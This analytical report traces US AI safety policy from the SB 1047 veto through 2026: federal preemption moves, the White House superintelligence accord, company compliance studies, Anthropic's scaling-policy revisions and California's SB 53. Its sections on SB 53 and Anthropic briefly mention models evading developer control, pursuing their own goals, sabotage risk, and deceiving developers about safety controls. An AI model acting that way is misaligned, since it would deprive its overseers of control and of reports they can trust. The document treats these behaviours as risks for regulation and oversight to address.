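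## What became of the promises and federal efforts that opponents pointed to?

Less than four months after Newsom's veto, President Trump revoked the only binding federal measure that opponents of SB 1047 had cited, and by October 2026 Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. The companies' promises lasted longer, but companies kept the White House commitments unevenly, and some published safety reports or frameworks late. In February 2026 Anthropic, whose framework had been a model for many of the others, dropped its promise to pause.

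### Federal efforts since the veto

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the companies' promises remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had therefore still promised to publish its red-team results, but it no longer had to report them to the government.

The three bills that OpenAI had endorsed also failed, lapsing when that Congress ended in January 2025. Of the three, the Future of AI Innovation Act mattered most for safety because it would have given the U.S. AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Without one, the Institute depended on whoever ran the Commerce Department.

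In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center continued to test models by agreement with developers, as SIIA and CTA had hoped, and this part of the opponents' case held up best. A year later Trump ordered another scheme, also voluntary for developers, under which the government would examine frontier models before their release, apparently because of their cyber capabilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

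In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, without creating any federal safety rules to replace state rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban.

In December 2025, Trump then acted on his own. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to attach conditions to some broadband funding. A president can't override a state statute by executive order, so the outcome depended on the courts and Congress.

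In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from holding developers liable when others use their models unlawfully, according to The Decoder's *White House AI plan hands Big Tech the federal preemption*. Either provision would have blocked much of SB 1047. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, and decide how their own agencies use AI. The plan relied on existing agencies and industry standards rather than a new regulator. The Decoder describes sections on child protection, electricity costs, copyright and political speech, but mentions no requirement that frontier developers test their models.

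The plan would have kept states from regulating frontier AI, as OpenAI had wanted in 2024, but without the federal rules that were supposed to replace state ones. Opponents could not have foreseen this when they wrote, because the election was still undecided.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, two years to the day after the veto, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

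1. Internal controls to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, and to make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Annual outside audits were one of SB 1047's main additions to what companies had promised by 2024, and three of the bill's opponents, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have now accepted a version of them. The accord's version is weaker. It is voluntary, and none of the four steps obliges a company to publish what the auditor finds or to hold back a dangerous model. Crowell & Moring report that Trump called the approach "self-policing", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms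 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

No company or official is known to have cited the accord as a reason to reject a state law. That means little so far, because the accord is very recent and California's legislature finished its 2026 session a month before the signing. The vice president came closest to making that argument at the signing event, when he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

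The accord's wording complicates its use as an argument against a state bill. The signatories agreed that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but did not specify whose laws. The 2023 White House commitments did not specify this either.

### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the 2023 promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, three months after the veto. They covered the original 15 companies and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

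The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. So the opponents' claim that the work was already being done was most accurate for the companies SB 1047 was mainly aimed at.

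It was less accurate for the promises closest to the bill's purpose. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed their models for every kind of risk listed in the commitments. Only the same two showed that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through their August 2024 agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero on protecting their model weights, and Anthropic alone described a programme for detecting insider threats. (Wang and colleagues give the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits the company scores they report.)

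The overall average also slightly overstates how well the companies kept their promises. The highest-scoring promise, with an average of 92%, concerned marking AI-generated images and audio. Half the companies passed those indicators automatically because they did not make models that produce either.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may sensibly keep quiet about it. Because the July 2023 wording was so narrow, the researchers also scored some companies on conduct the companies had not strictly promised. They scored other cases generously. For example, Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms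 prevents it from detecting some abuse.

The scores also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did. A company that would have red-teamed its models anyway scores the same as one that started because it had promised to. To tell the two apart, Wang and colleagues suggested that companies report what they have done about a promise six months after making it.

MIT Technology Review did an earlier check on the first anniversary of the commitments, based on the companies' own answers to its questions. Wang and colleagues describe its results as broadly similar to theirs, with more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and reporting to the public.

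Journalists and academics could check only what was visible from outside a company. They could not see how well it guarded its model weights, which an auditor under SB 1047 could have checked.

### Late and missing documents

Publication is easier to check, and companies missed some of their own deadlines. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later, saying the release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report because it did not consider it a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the model's safety report in August.

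These cases vary in seriousness. OpenAI's explanation fits the wording of the 2023 commitments, which covered only models stronger than those already available. Google's explanation is less convincing, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models in the world when the public started using it, and people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. xAI did not break the White House commitments, because it had never signed them, but it had signed the ones in Seoul.

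Some companies also missed the February 2025 deadline they had accepted in Seoul for publishing safety frameworks. xAI published a draft that month and promised a revised version within three months, but took six. Others had published nothing a year later. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counted twelve companies with such frameworks by March 2026, including Anthropic. Sixteen companies had made the promise in Seoul, so by that count at least four had still not kept it. The real number is probably higher, because METR's list of twelve includes Magic, which was not among the sixteen.

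The frameworks that did exist kept changing. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

### Anthropic's revisions

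Anthropic has changed its policy more often than that, and has documented the changes better. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the changes and of its own lapses. In October 2024, for example, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin its policy called for. These were minor failures and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them, but in both cases it also loosened the rule it had failed to meet.

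The table lists the main changes since the first version. It draws mostly on the log at the end of the July 2026 policy, where Anthropic explains most of the changes.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Tests every six months instead of every three; no fixed sixfold margin; a wider exception for cases where a competitor lacks equivalent safeguards |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance |
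| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Complete rewrite; no general promise to pause; new public goals and risk reports |
| April 2026 | 3.1 and 3.2 | A statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause; more power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
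| July 2026 | 3.4 | A revised threshold for AI research; unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Some of these changes were improvements, such as the trust's new power to request an outside review. Others are hard to judge from outside. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, which looks convenient. It said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. That is plausible, but no outsider had to agree before the change took effect.

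### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy still opened by calling it a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards (Anthropic version 2.2). Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations for the industry.

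Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This promise ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case it would wait until it matched them. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with careless rivals, a situation in which a pause would have the greatest downsides and outsiders might most want one. The July 2026 version adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

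When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change, the first of which was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy said that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also found its own thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped to use the thresholds to persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results were not much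 use for that.

The last reason was political. Anthropic wrote that governments had moved slowly and that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level". It said one company might be unable to take some of the precautions in its old policy without government help, and cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

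This account supports both sides of the 2024 argument. Lofgren and others had said that the science of testing was too immature to support the bill, and after two and a half years of experience with the oldest framework, Anthropic said something similar about its own thresholds. But opponents had also told legislators to trust voluntary action and wait for Washington, and Anthropic now cited federal inaction as one reason it could not keep a voluntary promise. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

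### How critics read the change

Critics disagreed about how firm the old promise had been. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors made none. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to keep its commitments.

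Williams and Freund confirm that Anthropic's promise had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency". From October 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the promise was binding, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if competition is the problem.

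They nevertheless came to see the change as better than the alternatives. In their view, a company misleads the public if it leaves a promise in place that it does not intend to honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic can say that a risk is high and explain why it is going ahead anyway. It has promised to do this in risk reports every three to six months, which also cover some models it uses only internally. But Anthropic writes these reports itself, and must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

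One episode shows this incentive. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Reaching the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one and turned the obligation into a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic was not hiding the problem, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, but it raised the threshold just as it became unsure whether the model had reached it.

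Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He saw this as the end of the company's experiment in "voluntary self-government". He concluded that its staff would do what they thought right and that others would have to decide how far to trust them. He did not conclude that the staff had stopped caring about safety.

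Some advocates of company frameworks had never expected them to work without law. One, who had spent time refining the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies were not "a substitute for regulation". After the rewrite, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the whole approach had depended on the policies turning into regulation, which now seemed extremely unlikely. California, New York and the European Union had by then adopted rules requiring safety frameworks, so the comment is too pessimistic about regulation in general, but it is fairer about rules that could make a company stop.

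### Would SB 1047 have kept the promises in place?

SB 1047 would have let Anthropic change its policy, since developers could have amended their protocols. But whatever changes it made, the company would still have had to take reasonable care and would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. By February 2026, an auditor would have been checking its compliance.

The bill would also have partly addressed Anthropic's worry about competition, because it would have imposed the same duties on every developer of a covered model doing business in California, though not on developers that stayed out of the state. It would not have solved the problem of measurement. If Anthropic could not tell whether its own model had crossed a line it had drawn itself, a court would have struggled to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable.

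Anthropic's conduct under a policy that nobody could enforce is also a poor guide to what it, or any other developer, would have done under the threat of a lawsuit. Fear of the Attorney General might have led developers to keep stricter rules or to write vaguer ones. Nobody can know whether the law would have survived. A statute that let California block a model's release would have been an obvious target for Trump's litigation task force, and it might have increased Senate support for the ten-year ban on state AI laws, which got only one vote.

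## How did SB 53 turn company frameworks into legal duties?

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million each time they don't. The law lists topics the framework must cover but otherwise lets developers decide what goes into it. Senator Wiener built the bill around the report of a working group that Governor Newsom set up on the day he vetoed SB 1047. The group put more weight on independent checking than legislators did.

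### What the governor's working group recommended

The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that the state should draw on what developers know about their own models but make sure that somebody else can check it. It did not endorse or oppose any particular bill.

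The group gave voluntary frameworks some credit because many companies had published thresholds that were supposed to trigger safety measures, though it was too early to know whether the companies could be held to them. The group was less impressed by how much companies disclosed. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they published, and they averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about their efforts to reduce those risks. These scores measure openness, so a company that had excellent safeguards but published little would also have scored badly.

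The group used the tobacco and oil industries to show what can go wrong when companies hold the best evidence about their own products. Cigarette makers campaigned to cast doubt on the harms of smoking, which their own research had confirmed. ExxonMobil called global warming forecasts speculative, though its own scientists had made fairly accurate ones. Bommasani and colleagues stressed that they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. They concluded that disclosure is not enough unless outsiders can verify it. They also noted that weak federal rules on cigarettes had overridden states' tougher ones, which was relevant in June 2025 because the Senate was considering the House's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

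The group therefore recommended outside evaluation of models, and legal protection for the researchers who do it, because companies' terms of service often prohibit such work. It also wanted a system for reporting harmful incidents and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Most existing whistleblower laws protect people who report law-breaking, so an employee who revealed that a company had released a model in breach of its own safety policy might have had no protection, because the breach might have been legal.

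Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The group replied, in effect, that evidence includes forecasts, simulations and adversarial tests as well as harm that has already happened. It also thought the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and much of its support came from the companies. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological weapons. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning for cyberattack capabilities.

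All three companies had frameworks that called for tests like these, so voluntary frameworks had supplied part of the case for legislation. But the state could learn the results only because the companies had chosen to publish them, even though the results might be used against them.

### Which developers the law covers

In the enacted text of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature treats the existing frameworks as a reason to legislate. It found that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of those developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

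The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 sets no minimum training cost. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting companies that control it or that it controls. Only large frontier developers have to write a framework.

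The revenue test spares start-ups, but a company's revenue does not reliably indicate how dangerous its models are. A laboratory could raise billions, train one of the strongest models and not be required to have a framework because its revenue was small. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size for this reason. Legislators acknowledged in the law's text that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and might then require another law. By January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

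The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of these things:

- Giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
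- Evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition covers only the harms it lists, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered other harms of comparable severity. SB 53 seems to exclude an attack on a power grid in which a hacker directs a model step by step, because a human is overseeing the model. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack, and the July 2025 version of SB 53 covered models that could "assist in" one.

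### What developers must publish and follow

A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects:

1. Using national and international standards and industry best practice.
2. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them.
3. Applying safeguards based on the test results.
4. Reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.
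5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards.
6. Updating the framework.
7. Protecting unreleased model weights.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes.
10. Managing risks from internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight.

Most of this was already in Anthropic's first policy in some form. The developer does not have to meet a particular standard on any of the ten. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators dated 11 September, the bill only required developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

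The most important requirement in SB 53 is that a developer must "comply with" its own framework. A company that promises to test whether a model could help with biological weapons before every release, and then skips the test, now breaks the law. Before SB 53, a broken safety promise was mainly a matter for the Federal Trade Commission under its rules on deception. Now California's Attorney General can also act, and only has to show that the company did not do what it wrote.

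*What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described SB 53 as a bill that "codifies these voluntary commitments". That is accurate for the promise to write and publish a framework, but it overstates how far the bill codified the others. For example, SB 53 enforces the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous only against companies that have included that promise in their frameworks.

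A company must review its framework once a year. It may change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter on this point because it required the company to publish a change before acting on it. The Attorney General can punish a company for not publishing its reasons, but the law doesn't set a standard for judging those reasons.

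Under SB 53, precise promises are also riskier for a company than vague ones. The difference is greater than under SB 1047 because SB 53 lacks the older bill's demand for checkable detail and its duty of reasonable care. A cautious lawyer therefore has more reason to advise a company to promise less. But companies also have reason to promise more, to protect their reputations and avoid the embarrassment of publishing a weaker plan than their rivals.

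Developers also have to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large ones must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A company can include this information in the system card or model card it already publishes, but it can no longer wait until after the release to publish it. Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be a violation if the model exceeded the computing threshold.

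Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment of models they use internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. Anthropic had complained in August 2024 that nothing stopped a company from doing this. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, which is sensible because tests in this field often turn out to be wrong.

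### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The committee hoped these reports would help the state deal with potential harms before they became catastrophes. But three of the four kinds of incident in the law involve harm that has already happened: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. If a company discovers that a hostile government has copied its weights, SB 53 does not require it to report the theft until someone is hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours.

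The fourth kind is the exception because it should give the state a warning before anyone is harmed, provided the developer notices the deception involved. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Wiener's office gave the example of a model that lies about how well the controls against helping with biological weapons are working, and called the requirement a world first.

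The whistleblower rules forbid frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for instance, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern through it.

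Other employees, such as an engineer in another department, can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of statutes. Under SB 53, a large developer that ignores its framework violates a statute, so the general law now protects employees who report it. This closes much of the gap that the working group had identified. The general law does not clearly protect that engineer for warning that the framework itself is too weak.

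### One broken plan under both bills

A hypothetical company with $600 million in revenue spends $150 million on computing power to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. Both bills would have covered it. Its published plan requires biological-weapons tests before release, but the company skips them to launch on time.

| What happens | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is harmed and there is no imminent threat | No percentage-based penalty, but a court could order the company to comply | Up to $1 million |
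| The breach leads to deaths | Up to $15 million, or $45 million for a later violation, plus possible damages | Up to $1 million |
| The company follows its plan, but the plan is careless, and people die | The same penalties if it failed to take reasonable care | No penalty |
| The company drops the tests from its plan, then releases the model | It would still have had to take reasonable care | No penalty if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |

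The $15 million and $45 million are 10% and 30% of the computing cost. SB 53 is tougher on a breach that harms no one, because the Attorney General can seek money before there is a victim or an emergency. Anthropic had proposed roughly this kind of early enforcement in July 2024. Once someone is hurt, the maximum under SB 1047 rises to at least fifteen times the maximum under SB 53, which does not change.

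The maximum penalty of $1 million is two-thirds of 1% of what this company spent on computing, and the company earns $1 million in about 15 hours. If a week's delay for testing would cost it more than $1 million in sales, the penalty alone gives it no financial reason to run the tests. A court must fit the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a harmless lapse would probably cost the company less.

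The total could be higher if the company broke several rules. For example, skipping the tests and then announcing that it had run them would be two violations. SB 53 does not define how to count violations of a framework, so it is unclear whether skipping five tests is one violation or five.

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements. If the company in this example had revenue of $400 million, SB 53 would not require it to have a framework and would provide no civil penalty even if it lied about catastrophic risk.

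SB 53 does not change existing negligence law, so the families of people who died could still sue. A plan that the company had published and ignored would help their lawyers.

### What legislators left out

Wiener's office emphasised that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms". The law reduces SB 1047's duty of reasonable care to an unenforceable finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". It also drops SB 1047's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, its annual statement of compliance and its checks on cloud customers.

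SB 53 got weaker over the summer of 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, described a bill with annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audits in amendments dated 5 September, a week before the final votes. The September analysis acknowledged that this departed from the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

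| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 during summer 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company size | No revenue test; training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None; developers describe how they use third parties |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developers disclose whether they have it | Not mentioned |
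| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Theft of model weights | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days if death or injury results |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Required before use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |

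Legislators made a less noticeable cut to the transparency reports. The July text would have required a developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons. It would also have required disclosure of how much time outside evaluators had with the model and whether the developer had restricted what they could tell the public. The enacted law requires developers to disclose only the extent to which evaluators were involved. The working group had wanted the public to know how thorough and independent such evaluations were.

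Without audits, the state depends heavily on employees and the companies' own publications to learn whether a company has violated its framework. Removing contractors from the whistleblower protections made violations even harder to detect, because outside testers and auditors are among the people most likely to notice them. The smaller penalty is a less serious weakness, since a $10 million maximum would not have deterred the largest developers much more than $1 million does, though it might have mattered to a company near the revenue threshold.

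### Who supported and opposed the bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. Anthropic (2025) cited company frameworks much as Wiener had, saying the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. It warned that without the law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. Anthropic still preferred federal regulation but expected AI to advance before Washington acted.

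Anthropic contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that complying with "all these precise tests" would have been too rigid. The final version of SB 1047 would have let developers choose their own tests, so those criticisms don't fit its testing requirements. They apply better to the bill's audit rules and other fixed duties.

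Anthropic had good reason to like SB 53, which included several changes that legislators had refused it in 2024. The bill gave developers 15 days to report incidents and left out checks on cloud customers, protection for contractors and any open-ended category of harm. But it also left out Anthropic's proposal to make developers liable if their poor plans contributed to a catastrophe. Nor does SB 53 resolve the company's 2024 worry about weak plans, since a developer can write a weak plan and follow it perfectly. In its endorsement, Anthropic partly acknowledged this by asking for developers to give more detail about their tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules.

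The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The committee's list of supporters also includes the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media and the University of California. Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Business Software Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, the Insights Association and the technology trade group TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

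OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz are on neither side of the committee's list, but they may not have been neutral, since a company can lobby without registering a position. According to a Politico report that KQED linked to, OpenAI and others appeared to have had input into the September amendments.

The California Chamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote jointly to Wiener, and the committee quoted most of their letter. In the quoted passages, the three groups relied on the governor's own experts, citing the working group's caution about thresholds based on company size. They pointed to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, as proof that small companies can build influential models, and wrote that leaving such companies out ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". A year earlier, the Chamber's coalition had told Newsom that the threats in no way appeared imminent. The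 coalition had also cited the White House commitments and company frameworks that year, but the three groups did not mention either in the quoted passages, or argue that California should leave the matter to Washington.

The point about size is sound, though it is hard to reconcile with business groups' defence of start-ups in 2024. The groups made better arguments on enforcement. They wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and to be fined only for material failures. The correction period would have been reasonable for a late document but too generous for skipped safety tests, because a company could have released the model first and run the tests only if the Attorney General objected. Some opponents had argued in 2024 that existing law was enough, and the groups now made the same argument about whistleblower protections.

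SB 53 lets developers follow some federal standards in place of its own, but only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it violates SB 53 if it doesn't. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that chose it. The law has no such option for the duty to write and follow a framework, so signing the White House or Seoul commitments, or letting the federal government test a model, does not satisfy that duty.

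### Newsom's signature

The Senate had passed an early version by 37 votes to 0 in May, before the working group finished its report. The Assembly passed the final bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025). The Senate accepted the changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Unlike SB 1047, the bill had won the votes of more than two-thirds of each house, enough to override a veto if every supporter voted the same way again.

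Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He called it "first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation that builds public trust" in a press release quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). In his veto message, he had warned that SB 1047 might give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models. That objection applies more strongly to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. Like SB 1047's requirements, those duties don't depend on whether a model is used in a high-risk setting.

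Newsom could fairly say that SB 53 addressed his complaint about evidence, since it followed months of work by experts he had chosen. It also met his demand that developers adopt safety protocols. He had asked for "severe consequences for bad actors" that were "clear and enforceable". The consequences in SB 53 are fairly clear, and the Attorney General can enforce them, but a $1 million penalty is not severe for a company with revenue of more than $500 million a year.

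## Has SB 53 held developers to their frameworks?

It is too early to say, and hard to tell from outside. Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect in January 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating its own framework by releasing a model. OpenAI denied it, and the Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

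### Which frameworks the law enforces

Each large developer has to publish its framework on its own website. No state agency has to collect the frameworks, approve them or list the companies that should have one, so there is no official count of the companies that have complied. An outsider who suspects that a company has failed to publish must first work out whether it exceeds the law's thresholds for revenue and computing power. Companies often keep their computing figures private, and privately held companies don't have to disclose their revenue either.

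OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the clearest example of a voluntary framework that became legally binding. When the watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it, the company disputed what the framework meant but not that SB 53 applied to it. The framework includes an escape clause, added in April 2025, in case a competitor released a risky system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can use that clause as written and still comply with SB 53.

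SB 53 requires frameworks to address some topics that the White House commitments did not, such as models that a company uses only internally. But a company can meet the requirement by describing a modest approach.

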